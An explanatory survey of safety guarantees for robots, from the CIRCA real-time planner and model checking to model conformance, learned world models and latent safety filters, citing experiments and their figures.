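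One version of the conveyor task had more than 5,100 possible states. The planner generated only 330 of them, and its final plan kept the world within a safely controlled set of 158. But the plan involved only eight actions and eleven features, and each additional feature could still multiply the number of states.

### Leaving out irrelevant details

Musliner later worked at Honeywell with Robert Goldman and others on reducing the number of states. *Dynamic Abstraction Planning* (Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, 1997) describes a planner that starts with very rough descriptions and adds detail only where it needs it.

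Suppose a state specifies only that the emergency light is on. The robot should press the button, but it can do so only if its gripper is empty, and the state doesn't specify whether it is. The planner therefore splits the state in two. The robot presses the button in the state where the gripper is empty, and the planner needs another solution for the state where it is full. States in which the light is off still don't need to specify whether the gripper is empty.

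A rough description stands for many detailed states at once. The planner therefore accounts for an outside change if it is possible in any of those states, but chooses an action only if the robot can perform it in all of them. Leaving out a detail may make the planner account for dangers that don't exist, but it can't make the planner miss a real one.

In the largest conveyor problem that Goldman and colleagues tested, the original planner generated 826 states in 222 seconds, and the new one generated 89 in 1.13 seconds. The new planner needed three descriptions to cover all the situations in which the robot should press the button, whereas the original had listed 54 states. But the new planner did not yet work out all the timing requirements, so the comparison is only approximate.

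*Abstraction for Real-time Intelligent Control*, by Goldman, Musliner and colleagues, later compared the original planner with a new one. The comparison left out temporal transitions, so neither planner had to prove that its actions would come in time, and it added outside events that had no effect on the robot's goal. For a task with n steps and m irrelevant events, the original planner generated (n + 1) × 2^m states. Three steps and three events gave 32 states, and three steps and ten events would give 4,096. The new planner needed four states in either case because it didn't have to include the irrelevant features.

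The new planner's advantage was smaller when the robot's actions depended on outside events, because it chose poor features for splitting its states. It still produced fewer states than the original planner, but needed so much extra bookkeeping that it was not much faster. Goldman and colleagues had identified the fault in how it selected features but had not yet corrected it.

### How much time is left

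A second problem, which leaving out features does not solve, is that the time remaining before a failure depends on how the robot reached its present state. Goldman, Musliner and Pelican, in *Model-based Verification for Automatic Synthesis of Real-time Controllers*, compare this to finding a bomb in a room. To know whether there is time to throw it out of the window, one must know both how fast one can throw and how long the timer has been running.

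Recording the elapsed time in every state would give the planner far too many states. If n processes can each take up to k units of time, their clocks multiply the number of states by up to k^n. Three processes of 100 units each could multiply it by a million. The problem is worst when slow and fast processes occur together, such as a rocket engine that takes a long time to warm up and a sensor test that takes a fraction of a second.

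CIRCA calculates the least time that could be left before a failure in each state, whatever route the robot took to get there. Suppose a failure can occur 30 seconds after a danger begins. On one route into a state, the danger begins only when the robot arrives, so the robot has the full 30 seconds. On another, the danger may already have been present for up to 12 seconds, which could leave only 18. The planner assumes 18 seconds in both cases.

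This method never overestimates the time available, but it can reject safe plans. Goldman and colleagues give an example in which two conditions each lapse from time to time, and each causes a failure if the robot doesn't restore it soon enough. A simple plan can restore both in time, but CIRCA can't find it because the planner calculates the worst case for each danger separately, even if no single route could produce both worst cases together.

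The original model also could not rely on a helpful process. Goldman and colleagues noticed this when they considered the Cissini spacecraft's entry into orbit around Saturn, which Gat had proposed as a problem that no AI planner of the time could handle. Cassini needed a working inertial reference unit, a device used for navigation, and carried a spare. A unit must warm up before use, but CIRCA had no maximum delay for outside processes, so it could never conclude that a unit would be ready.

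Later versions added a fourth kind of transition, for processes that are certain to finish within a known time. In Goldman and colleagues' example, warming up a spare unit takes between 45 and 90 units of time. If the active unit breaks while the engine is running, the spacecraft may fail after only 5 units of time. The spare would not be ready if it were switched on then, so the spacecraft has to warm it up in advance.

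### Checking plans with a model checker

Later versions of CIRCA use model checking to track time along each route. *Planning via Model Checking* (Kabanza and Thiébaux, 2002) describes this as comparing a model of a system with a logical requirement to find inconsistencies. Engineers had long checked hardware circuits and network protocols this way. CIRCA translates each plan into a timed automaton, a network of states and transitions with clocks that measure how long processes have been running. The model checker then determines whether any sequence of changes, with any timing the model allows, leads to failure. It can follow several dangers along the same route, so it doesn't have to combine worst cases that can't occur together.

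The planner still works with states that contain no clocks. It picks a reachable state, chooses an action for it, and has the model checker test whether the plan so far can reach failure. If so, the planner revises an earlier choice. Otherwise it moves on to another reachable state, until it has dealt with all of them.

Most of these checks apply to unfinished plans. The model checker treats any state without a chosen action as safe and assumes that nothing further happens there. An unfinished plan that passes may therefore still be unsafe, but one that fails is not worth completing. Only the last check, when every reachable state has a chosen action, proves that the plan is safe in the model.

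When a plan fails, the model checker also returns a path that leads to the failure. In *Guiding Planner Backjumping Using Verifier Traces* (Goldman, Pelican and Musliner, 2004), the planner uses this path to find the choice responsible. Suppose it has chosen actions for states 1, 2 and 3, and then finds that the world can also move from state 1 to state 4, where no action is fast enough to prevent failure. Ordinary backtracking would first try every alternative for states 3 and 2, although neither contributes to the failure. The path to failure contains only states 1 and 4, so the planner can go straight back to its choice for state 1.

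Goldman and colleagues proved that these jumps never skip a safe plan. On one large robot-arm problem, ordinary backtracking found no solution within the 20-minute time limit, while the new method solved it in 4.9 seconds. The difference was smaller on a version of the Cassini problem, where the time fell from 1.5 seconds to 0.9.

The new method can also show more quickly that no safe plan exists. In a simpler robot-arm problem, ordinary backtracking took about 500 milliseconds to reach this conclusion, and the new method took 85. Work on the approach continued for many years. In 2018, Goldman, Bryce and colleagues reported to the US Air Force in *HyCIRCA* on formal methods for building and verifying autonomous systems that combine computers with physical machinery.

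## When a proof about the model holds for the world

CIRCA's planner proves that a robot is safe in a modelled world. The proof applies to a real robot only if the robot and its surroundings never do anything that the model rules out. The full argument has four premises:

- The model includes everything that the surroundings can do.
- The plan keeps the robot safe in the model.
- The sensors and actions work as the model describes.
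- The robot runs the plan on schedule.

If all four are true, the robot is safe. Let M be the set of courses of events that the model allows under the plan, W the set of courses that can really happen, and S the set of courses without a failure. The planner proves that M lies inside S. The other three premises together mean that W lies inside M, so W lies inside S. Mathematics can establish that M lies inside S, but only evidence about the physical machine and the place where it works can show that W lies inside M.

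### How each premise can fail

The conveyor arm in the earlier example checks the belt every 6 seconds and needs 3 seconds to check for a part and grip it. The model specifies that a part stays for at least 10 seconds. But a worker might put an extra part in a gap on the belt, 5 inches ahead of the next part. The belt moves at 1 inch per second, so the next part would push the extra one off after 5 seconds, possibly before the arm reached it. The planner's reasoning would be correct, but the model left out something that could happen in the arm's surroundings. The same problem arises if the robot starts in a state that the planner did not include among its starting states.

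A planner can also make a mistake when its model is correct. For example, if the three actions that respond to the emergency light must take no more than 30 seconds in total, a faulty planner might allow 30 seconds for each and accept a plan that could take almost 90 seconds. These errors are the easiest to find because a separate program can check the plan against the model without testing the real robot.

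A proof that a self-driving car avoids every pedestrian whose path it knows does not cover a pedestrian whom its sensors detect but whose path it fails to predict. *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next 4.4 seconds, the software for the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, kept changing her classification between "other", vehicle, bicycle and unknown. After each change, the car stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it never worked out where she was going.

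Musliner and colleagues require a robot's sensors to distinguish any states that call for different actions. They accept that a guarantee can only be probabilistic where the sensors can't do this. They also argue that these requirements apply to any system that promises to act in time, not only CIRCA. Such a system must know how long its tests and actions take and that they will succeed, because starting an action on time is useless if the action has no effect.

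The last premise is that the control program runs on time. The arm in the example has 1 second to spare, so if its computer pauses the program for 2 seconds to do other work, a part may fall. The CIRCA prototype ran on a UNIX computer, where such pauses were possible. In the full design, the real-time subsystem only runs the timetable, so Musliner and colleagues wrote that the model's guarantees are "equally valid in the real world". That claim is too strong, because a robot can keep to its timetable even when its model of the world is wrong.

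### Why extra behaviour is safer than missing behaviour

The model must allow everything the world can do, and it may allow more. Suppose a part really stays on the belt for at least 10 seconds, and the designer enters 8 to be cautious. The preemption rule then requires the arm to check the belt at intervals under 5 seconds instead of under 7. The arm checks more often than it needs to, but it still catches every part. If the designer enters 12 instead, the rule allows any interval under 9 seconds. An arm that checks every 8 seconds could then take 11 seconds to grip a part, and the part may have fallen by then.

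Extra states can make the planner miss a safe plan, although Musliner and colleagues describe wasted effort as the only problem with them. If the cautious designer enters 3 seconds, no plan can satisfy the rule, because checking for a part and gripping it already takes 3 seconds. The planner would report that the task has no safe plan, even though one exists.

A missing state can leave the robot without a reaction or trigger the wrong one. CIRCA shortens its tests by ignoring states that the model rules out, so the robot could try to press the emergency button while its arm is busy. Some omissions are harmless, such as a part in an unlisted colour, but the planner cannot tell which ones are harmful because it reasons only about the states in its model.

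### Where minimum delays come from

The model's most important numbers are its minimum delays, such as the 10 seconds that a part stays on the belt. Musliner and Durfee name two sources for these delays. One is experience with the same or similar surroundings; in their example, drivers know that no green light lasts less than 5 seconds. The other is a calculation from the speed of an underlying process, such as dividing the 10 inches between parts by the belt's speed of 1 inch per second.

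A calculated minimum delay is more reliable than one taken from past arrivals, because the next delay could be shorter than any on record. The calculation covers parts that nobody has observed, as long as the spacing and belt speed stay within their limits. An engineer can enforce both limits, for example by putting slots on the belt and a speed limiter on the motor. If someone changes the speed, the formula gives the new minimum delay, whereas without it the robot would have to collect a new record of arrivals.

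The calculation still requires assumptions, but it replaces one about time with ones about distance and speed, which are easier to inspect. The worker who puts an extra part on the belt violates the distance assumption. CIRCA did not try to learn minimum delays from experience, and had only rudimentary, task-specific methods for calculating them.

### Conformance

A model conforms to a real system if the model allows everything the system does, that is, if W lies inside M. Engineers usually fit a model by minimizing its average prediction error, which does not achieve conformance. Such a model describes the system well on average but gives no bound on how far the system can depart from it (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026, *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*).

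Lützow and colleagues distinguish three forms of conformance. Reachset conformance requires the model to allow every output of the system at the time it occurs. Trace conformance requires the model to be able to produce the whole sequence of outputs. In their example, a disturbance in the model shifts a resting pendulum left or right, and the next two readings both show that shift. The model therefore allows either side at each reading, but not left followed by right. If the real pendulum moved from left to right, the model could still be reachset-conformant, but it would not be trace-conformant. Simulation conformance also requires the model to match the system's internal state at every step, which would include the pendulum's speed if the only output were its angle.

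The right form of conformance depends on what the engineer wants to prove. Reachset conformance is enough to show that an arm never enters a forbidden area, because the arm cannot reach any position that is unreachable in the model. It does not preserve statements about order, such as that a traffic light always turns yellow between green and red, but trace conformance does. Musliner and Durfee's proof for the crossing vehicle relies on that order. The stricter forms generally need a model that allows more behaviour, which makes safety harder to prove.

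### Fitting a model to a real robot arm

In *Reachability-based Identification, Analysis, and Control Synthesis of Robot Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) built reachset-conformant models of a six-joint robot arm. They began with a simple equation for each joint that gives its acceleration from the control signal. They then added a disturbance to the joint's motion and an error to its position reading, both unknown but within fixed bounds.

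Given a starting state and a series of control signals, such a model yields a range of possible readings for each later moment. This range is the reachable set, and it grows as the bounds on the disturbance and the error widen. Liu and colleagues had a computer find the bounds that make the reachable sets as small as possible while still containing every recorded reading:

minimise Σₘ ∫ ‖Rₘ(t)‖ dt, subject to yₘ(t) ∈ Rₘ(t) for every test m and time t

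Here yₘ(t) is the reading at time t in test m, Rₘ(t) is the reachable set at that time, and ‖Rₘ(t)‖ is its size. For example, if the equations without any disturbance predict an angle of 30 degrees and the recorded angle is 30.2, the bounds must be wide enough for the reachable set to include 30.2.

Because these equations are linear, the reachable set has the same size and shape in every test, and only its position changes. The computer can therefore subtract the undisturbed prediction from each reading, pool the differences from all the tests, and fit one set around them for each time step. This turns the search for the bounds into a linear program, a standard type of problem, which the computer solved in seconds.

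The next step is to design the controller that keeps the arm on its intended path. The computer now chooses the controller's settings and the model's bounds together, to make the worst possible tracking error (the difference between the intended and actual motion) as small as the motors allow. Liu and colleagues then run the real arm with this controller and record new data. If all the readings lie within the model's reachable sets, the process ends. Otherwise, they add the new data to the old and repeat the calculation.

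The first dataset came from 33 minutes and 20 seconds of the arm moving towards random targets. The arm's computer took a reading every 4 milliseconds, and Liu and colleagues treated each reading as the start of a new test, which gave them 497,880 tests per joint. Neighbouring tests overlap, so the tests provide much less evidence than the same number of separate runs would.

Liu and colleagues compared six models. The simplest kind described only the joint's motion. The most detailed also included the program that estimates the joint's velocity and the delay in sending signals between the joint and the computer, which they took to be one 4-millisecond step in each direction. All six could account for the recorded data, because wider bounds make up for whatever the equations leave out. But the more detailed models did so with much smaller reachable sets. For the first joint, the sets' total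 size was 0.0322 with the simplest model and 0.0022 with the most detailed.

The missing delay became dangerous when Liu and colleagues used the models to design controllers. For the first joint, the simplest model predicted a tracking error of 0.16 on their scale, compared with 0.37 for the most detailed. Its predicted error was lower because a controller can correct errors very forcefully if its signals arrive at once. On the real arm, controllers designed with the models that lacked the delay corrected errors so forcefully that the arm became unstable. After Liu and colleagues added the new data, the bounds for these models had to be so wide that the computer could no longer find a workable controller. Only the two models that included the delay led to controllers that worked. The most detailed model needed a single round, and all the readings from a further run then lay within its reachable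 sets.

The models that failed had conformed to every reading in the first data set, but the new controllers then moved the arm in ways those 33 minutes had not included. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests had not brought out the relevant behaviour, and that provoking instability on purpose could endanger the robot and its operator. They recommend trying several models of differing detail and discarding those that fail, but say that knowing which effects to include takes experience.

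The successful model has the same limitation. It conforms to the recorded movements, but a heavier tool, a worn gear or a push from a passer-by could still move the arm outside the model's reachable sets. Lützow and colleagues calculate bounds on the probability that a model will also conform to behaviour it was not fitted to. The bounds hold for any probability distribution, provided the new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the recordings. In tests on two simulated systems and on data from an industrial robot, their models covered new behaviour more reliably than those from simpler methods, without needing larger sets. A safety proof that relies on such a bound shows only that the robot is safe with some probability, and it doesn't apply to an arm that has since been fitted with a heavier tool.

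### Checking the robot's picture of its surroundings

The conveyor arm works in one place, so its designers can describe the possible states in advance. A self-driving car must also build a picture of the road it is on, including the lanes, the signs, and the position and speed of everything nearby. Jha and colleagues call this picture the car's model and divide the case for safety into two parts. One part shows that the model is accurate and stays accurate as the world changes. The other shows that the car's actions are safe if the model is accurate.

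They consider it manageable to check that actions are safe, because even if an AI system plans the route, conventional software can check each planned action against everything that other road users might do. Most of the difficulty is then in the world model, so they want designers to concentrate on it, an approach they call model-centred assurance. The model must represent things such as pedestrians and lanes directly, because a checking program cannot apply the rule "don't hit a pedestrian" to variables that nobody can interpret.

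The picture can be inexact as long as it is "safely approximate", which means that any action that is safe according to the picture is also safe on the road. The car may therefore add dangers that might not exist. If a truck blocks the car's view, the car can include a "ghost" vehicle behind the truck and avoid any manoeuvre that would be unsafe if the ghost were real. The ghost limits what the car can do but, according to Jha and colleagues, cannot make the picture less safe.

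Omissions are harder to deal with, because the car may be unable to detect them. Jha and colleagues propose that the car use its picture to predict its next sensor readings, and treat a large error as a sign that something is wrong. This check would fail if, for example, the car's vision software could not recognise red cars. The picture would contain no red cars, so the car would predict none, and the software would report none. Because the two would match, the check would find no error before the car hit a red car.

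To find such faults before the car goes on the road, Jha and colleagues suggest driving it through a few million miles of simulation and comparing the picture it builds with the simulated world. This would expose the blindness to red cars if the simulator contains red cars and renders them realistically. But the simulator is also a model, so the test can miss anything the simulator's designers also left out. The approach was presented as a concept, without a case study.

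### Is a guarantee with assumptions worth having?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposed a similar argument for advanced AI systems. Developers would write a mathematical model of the world and a specification of what counts as safe. A verifier would then have to prove that the AI system meets the specification in that model.

Critics of such proposals argue that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where something may appear that no designer considered. A self-driving car may meet toddlers, deer, kangaroos or someone riding a new kind of vehicle. To be cautious enough, the car would have to recognise that it is facing something unfamiliar. It can do this only if its software represents unfamiliar things differently from familiar ones, and the critics believe nobody can guarantee that it will.

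Defenders reply that their claim is narrower, for example that a car will not cause an accident as long as certain assumptions hold. They compare this with proving that a program has no memory errors for an attacker to exploit. That proof is useful even though the attacker could still trick an employee into revealing a password. Some people in this debate prefer the name "provable safety modulo assumptions", which means safety proved under stated assumptions. Researchers could then measure progress by how much they reduce the assumptions.

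The two sides agree on what a proof can establish but disagree about how much of the danger lies outside its assumptions. The amount varies from case to case, since unexpected events are much more likely on a city street than on an enclosed conveyor.

Musliner and colleagues answered a similar objection in 1995 with an argument borrowed from John Stankovic, a researcher in real-time computing. They accept that the world may differ from the model and that the system may fail, but they argue that this does not justify making failure more likely by not trying to guarantee anything.

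This is a good reply to someone who would give up the guarantee for nothing. But guarantees have drawbacks, as Musliner and colleagues acknowledge. One is that the robot has to reserve time for worst cases that rarely happen. A designer could use some of that time to watch for dangers that the model leaves out. Whether this would make the robot safer depends on how common those dangers are compared with the worst cases, which the proof doesn't establish.

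Musliner and colleagues also reject the idea that a guaranteed system must be less flexible. They measure flexibility by the fraction of possible worlds that a system is known to be able to handle. An unguaranteed system can therefore score well only through testing, and a robot that copes well with surprises gets no credit until somebody has shown that it does.

### Plans that assume less

Marcel Schoppers introduced universal plans in 1987. According to Musliner and colleagues, a universal plan specifies a reaction for every state of the world, including states that should be impossible. It does not depend on the robot's actions succeeding or on the surroundings behaving in any particular way.

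Suppose someone takes a part out of the robot's gripper and puts it on the floor. If CIRCA's model does not include this event, its plan may have no suitable reaction. A universal plan has one if its designer provided a way to describe a part on the floor. But the universal plan cannot guarantee that the robot will pick up the next part in time, because it contains no assumption about how long that part will stay on the belt.

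Musliner and colleagues call CIRCA's plans "partial Universal Plans" because they specify reactions only for the states the model allows. In the version of the conveyor task with more than 5,100 possible states, CIRCA's final plan covered 158, while a universal plan would have to cover all of them. Musliner and colleagues recommend universal plans for environments the robot cannot control, where CIRCA's predictions would be uncertain and its actions might not achieve their goals.

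Schoppers later described how universal plans could keep a robot's behaviour within bounds if its sensor readings also stayed within bounds. This guarantee is limited, and it reintroduces an assumption about the world. When Musliner and colleagues wrote, universal plans still did not handle exact times, so they could not be used to show that a reaction would meet a deadline.

### Assumptions after deployment

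A model that conforms to the world when tested may not do so a year later. Zou's University of York article *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026) discusses a self-driving vehicle that engineers have validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. On the road, the vehicle must keep checking whether those conditions still hold. If visibility gets worse, it must detect the change and work out what the change means for safety.

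Zou separates this task from prediction. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility. To work out how the risk would change if visibility fell while the vehicle kept its present speed and sensors, an engineer needs to know what causes what, because other things may have changed along with visibility in the training data. Zou adds that the models behind modern AI systems usually come without a statement of the conditions under which they are valid. CIRCA's model at least contains explicit minimum delays, which an engineer can compare with the real belt.

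Zou warns that the planner, the simulator and the written safety case can also contain different assumptions about uncertainty and operating limits. Suppose a technician fits the conveyor with a faster motor and updates the simulator but not the planner. At 1.25 inches per second, parts that lie 10 inches apart stay on the belt for only 8 seconds. The arm that checks every 6 seconds and needs 3 to grip a part can now be a second too late, although its plan still passes every check against the planner's model.

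## World models learned from data

The world models described so far were either lists of states and transitions that a designer wrote or equations that engineers fitted to a robot's joints. A learned world model is usually a neural network trained on recordings of a robot's camera images and actions. It can predict events that nobody knows how to describe in equations, such as sweets spilling from an open bag. But it doesn't specify what can never happen, and CIRCA's proofs depend on that information.

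### How the model is trained and used

Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, use a typical design with two networks. An encoder turns recent camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state. A predictor takes the latent state and an action and predicts the next latent state. It can then use its own prediction as the starting point for the step after that. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the average prediction error:

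(1/H) Σₕ ‖ŝₕ − sₕ‖²

Here ŝₕ is the latent state predicted h steps ahead, sₕ is the latent state the encoder computes from the images recorded at that step, and H is the number of steps. The encoder could reduce this error to zero by mapping every image to the same latent state, so training also includes a term that keeps the latent states spread out.

To plan, a computer generates many candidate action sequences and uses the model to predict where each would lead. It often scores each sequence by how close its predicted latent state is to the latent state of a goal image. The robot carries out the start of the best sequence, takes a new image and plans again. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that engineers also use learned models to train controllers on experience the models generate. Such a controller may not use the model after training, but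 it can still retain the model's errors.

This training doesn't produce a minimum delay. Suppose half the parts on a conveyor stay for 10 seconds and half for 14, and a network learns to predict how long each part stays. If it can't tell the parts apart, it minimises the squared error by predicting 12 seconds for all of them. An arm that relied on this prediction could reach for some parts too late, as in the earlier example where the designer entered 12 seconds instead of 10.

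Some networks predict a probability for each outcome instead of a single value. Such a network could learn that both stays are common, but it would still have no list of possible changes. A very low probability for a 5-second stay may mean that such a stay is impossible or that nobody recorded one.

The latent state can also omit information about a danger, such as the scan result that identified explosive parts in an earlier example. Kim, Yuceel and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Shield*, point out that the training formula for their model contains "no direct physical-state or safety supervision". Training therefore does not specifically encourage the encoder to keep a detail that matters only for safety. For this reason, Wang and colleagues distinguish a latent state sufficient for a task from one sufficient for safety. According to *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for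 World Models* (2026), a safe and an unsafe state can even share one latent state. Any safety check that uses only the latent state must then treat them alike.

### Why a low average error does not secure good control

Engineers usually judge a learned model by its average error on recordings held out from training. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (You, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) argues that this is the wrong measure for planning. The recordings cover certain situations, but a planner also uses the model to predict what would happen in situations that its own candidate actions would create. The model may have no data on those situations, and its average error on the recordings doesn't limit how wrong it can be about them.

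For example, suppose an arm can choose among 100 plans for moving a part to a box, and the planner picks the plan with the smallest predicted final distance between the part and its slot. For 99 plans, the model's prediction is within 1 centimetre of the truth, and the best of them would leave the part 2 centimetres away. The remaining plan is a very fast swing that appears in no recording. The model predicts that the swing will land the part exactly in its slot, so the planner chooses it, but the part would fly out of the gripper and land 80 centimetres away. Testing the model on more recordings of ordinary movements would not reveal the error.

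You et al. call a bad plan with a low predicted cost a "hole". A planner that compares more plans has more chances to find one. If the model instead predicted a terrible result for a harmless plan, the planner would just avoid that plan.

They propose that the predicted cost of each candidate plan should match its true cost. Let D̂(u) be the predicted cost of plan u and D(u) its true cost. The planner chooses û, which has the lowest predicted cost, while u* has the lowest true cost. If g is the largest difference between predicted and true cost over all the candidates, then:

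D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The chosen plan is therefore at most 2g worse than the best one. In the example, g is 80 centimetres, so the loss can be at most 160 centimetres, and the actual loss is 78.

You et al. sometimes describe the objective more loosely, as accuracy for the plan the planner chooses. This accuracy isn't enough to find the best plan, because the model could overestimate the cost of a much better plan and the planner would pass it over. It may be enough for safety, since a robot with an accurate prediction for its chosen plan can reject that plan if it is dangerous. The theorem doesn't establish safety, because even the best available plan may be unsafe.

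They tested the argument on two simulated tasks: moving between two rooms and pushing a T-shaped block to a target. They trained some models to match recordings one step ahead and others to match them over several steps, repeating each kind of training three times. In the pushing task, the three models trained one step ahead had nearly the same prediction error on recordings (0.0089 to 0.0103), but the success rates of the planners using them ranged from 78 to 92 percent.

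Across all the models, prediction error was almost uncorrelated with success (rank correlation 0.024). Success had a correlation of 0.62 with a score for how accurately the model predicted the results of plans the planner might consider. In one training run, the version with the lowest prediction error succeeded in 90 percent of attempts, while the version saved one round earlier succeeded in 98 percent.

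This experiment was small, and it defined success as finishing the task rather than avoiding danger. Selecting models by the new score worked no better than selecting them by success. You and colleagues say they have not produced a "validated safety certificate". They also derive a more detailed bound from how fast errors grow outside the recorded data, but it can be very loose. In one artificial system, the bound on the loss was 564, while the actual loss was 11.9.

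Two suggested remedies are to record what happens in the situations the planner explores, or to penalise plans that go outside the recorded data. A penalty of 10 centimetres on the fast swing would be enough to make the planner choose an ordinary movement, but only if the planner first detects that the swing is unfamiliar.

### Predicting safety from images

Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, trained models to predict from recent camera images whether a robot would be safe a given number of steps later. Their "monolithic" designs predict safety directly from the images, while their "composite" designs first predict a future image or latent state and then evaluate whether it is safe.

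The tests covered eight designs on three systems: a simulated racing car that should stay on its track, a simulated cart that should keep a pole nearly upright, and a small physical car, the Donkey Car, that should stay in its lane. The table gives the best F1 score for each type of design. This score reaches 100 when a predictor identifies every safe case and never labels an unsafe one safe. The last column gives the percentage of unsafe cases that the designs labeled safe, as a range from the best design to the worst.

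| Robot | Steps ahead | Best direct F1 | Best two-stage F1 | Unsafe cases called safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 60 | 88.0 | 94.6 | 17–29% |
| Racing car | 120 | 80.9 | 89.4 | 24–39% |
| Racing car | 180 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 34–54% |
| Cart and pole | 10 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 3–15% |
| Cart and pole | 20 | 94.5 | 99.1 | 17–34% |
| Cart and pole | 30 | 95.2 | 95.2 | 28–46% |
| Donkey Car | 30 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 25–41% |
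| Donkey Car | 60 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 27–37% |
| Donkey Car | 90 | 77.2 | 77.2 | 37–48% |

Mao and colleagues conclude that two-stage designs do better over long horizons. At the longest horizons they tested, the best two-stage design outscored the best alternative only for the racing car and tied with it for the other two robots. Every design also missed more than a quarter of the unsafe cases at those horizons, which is far too many for a robot whose failures are catastrophic.

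Another weakness of two-stage designs is that the network that judges safety has to work with predicted images, which can be blurred or distorted. This network called 0.4 percent of unsafe cases safe on real images of the racing car, but 53 percent on a set of badly distorted predictions. Mao and colleagues reduced the latter figure to 7 percent by adjusting the network during use until it gave consistent answers for slightly altered copies of each image.

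Because yes-or-no predictions were so unreliable, they also had the networks estimate the probability of safety. They corrected the estimates on held-out data, so that situations given a 90 percent chance of being safe would turn out safe about 90 percent of the time. They then calculated a margin of error using conformal prediction, a statistical method that several of the systems below also use.

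In its basic form, conformal prediction requires only a set of past errors. Suppose an engineer takes 99 prediction errors from data the model was not trained on and sorts them from smallest to largest. If the next case comes from the same source as these 99, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than the 95th error. This holds however poor the model is, although a poor model's large errors make the margin wide.

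Mao and colleagues applied the method to groups of similar predictions. They repeatedly drew samples from each group and compared the average predicted probability with the fraction of cases that were safe. The average margin was 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the cart and 6 for the Donkey Car. In tests, the margins were wide enough in 96 to 99 percent of cases, above the target of 95.

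If the estimate is 90 percent and the margin is 9 percentage points, between 81 and 99 percent of the robots in a group of similar cases should be safe, but this doesn't establish whether any particular robot is. The formal prediction also covers only the final moment, so a car that left the track at step 30 and returned by step 60 would count as safe for a 60-step prediction. An interval of predictive sufficiency must cover every moment until the action is complete.

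### Latent safety filters

A safety filter checks each action that a controller or human operator proposes and replaces it if it would lead to failure. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such filters on learned world models. People labelled recorded images as showing a failure or not, and a network learned to give each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative if a failure is visible. A second network then learned to approximate a value V(z):

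V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }

Here z′ is the latent state that the model predicts after action a. V(z) is negative if a failure has already happened or if every available action leads to one. The computer learns V entirely from the model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to cause more real accidents. During operation, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action. If V would fall below a chosen threshold, it substitutes the action that keeps V as high as possible.

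In one test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one failed attempt, V was already negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28. Over 50 trials, red blocks fell 36 percent of the time without the filter and 20 percent with it.

Nakamura and colleagues then had a real arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. Their training data was 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills. They tested the filter on a controller that had learned a bad way of lifting the bag. The controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it. Three of those four spills involved a single Skittle. The filter also worked with bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer and so moved differently from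 the bags in the training data.

The threshold for V should be zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues set it to 0.3 on the real arm. They note that engineers often add such a margin to allow for numerical errors and delays. CIRCA's planner calculates its margin from worst-case execution times, but V isn't measured in seconds, so a threshold of 0.3 doesn't show how much delay the robot can tolerate. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their method "currently lacks formal assurances", because the model, the failure labels and V can all contain errors.

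In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show how a wrong prediction can mislead such a filter. They trained a model on recordings of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, its images showed the car jumping to a safe position elsewhere. A filter using this model would treat driving into the area as safe. This is the kind of hole that You and colleagues later described.

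To detect unfamiliar situations, Seo and colleagues train several extra networks, each from a different random starting point, to make the same prediction. Their predictions tend to differ more in situations with little training data. The new filter treats a large difference as a failure to avoid, just like a fallen block. If even the replacement action causes a large difference, the robot stops and asks for help.

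In a simulated comparison of the filters, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Over 1,000 starting positions, it failed in 41 percent of attempts without a filter, 30 percent with the earlier filter and 20 percent with the new one. The new filter also left more attempts unfinished, 8 percent compared with 1 percent. In a harder version with different block sizes, weights and friction, the failure rates were 52, 49 and 22 percent.

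A real robot arm then played Jenga, in which a player removes a block from a tower without making it fall. Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had each toppled the tower. The tower still fell in 82 percent of the replays with the earlier filter, but in 8 percent with the new one.

Seo and colleagues used conformal prediction to set how much the networks must disagree before a step counts as unfamiliar. For Jenga, they calibrated this threshold on 30 recordings. If a new run resembles these recordings, there is at least a 90 percent chance that the filter will classify at least 90 percent of its steps as familiar. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, because all the networks could make the same wrong prediction. Seo and colleagues say the guarantee covers only this component, not the safety of the robot.

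### Planning with calibrated errors

Several research groups have since extended this work. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that becomes more cautious when the model's recent predictions have been wrong. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) reports trials on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot with the filter running on a separate computer, which adds communication time to the gap between sensing and acting. A review, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), calls latent filters "indispensable empirical safeguards even without strict analytic guarantees".

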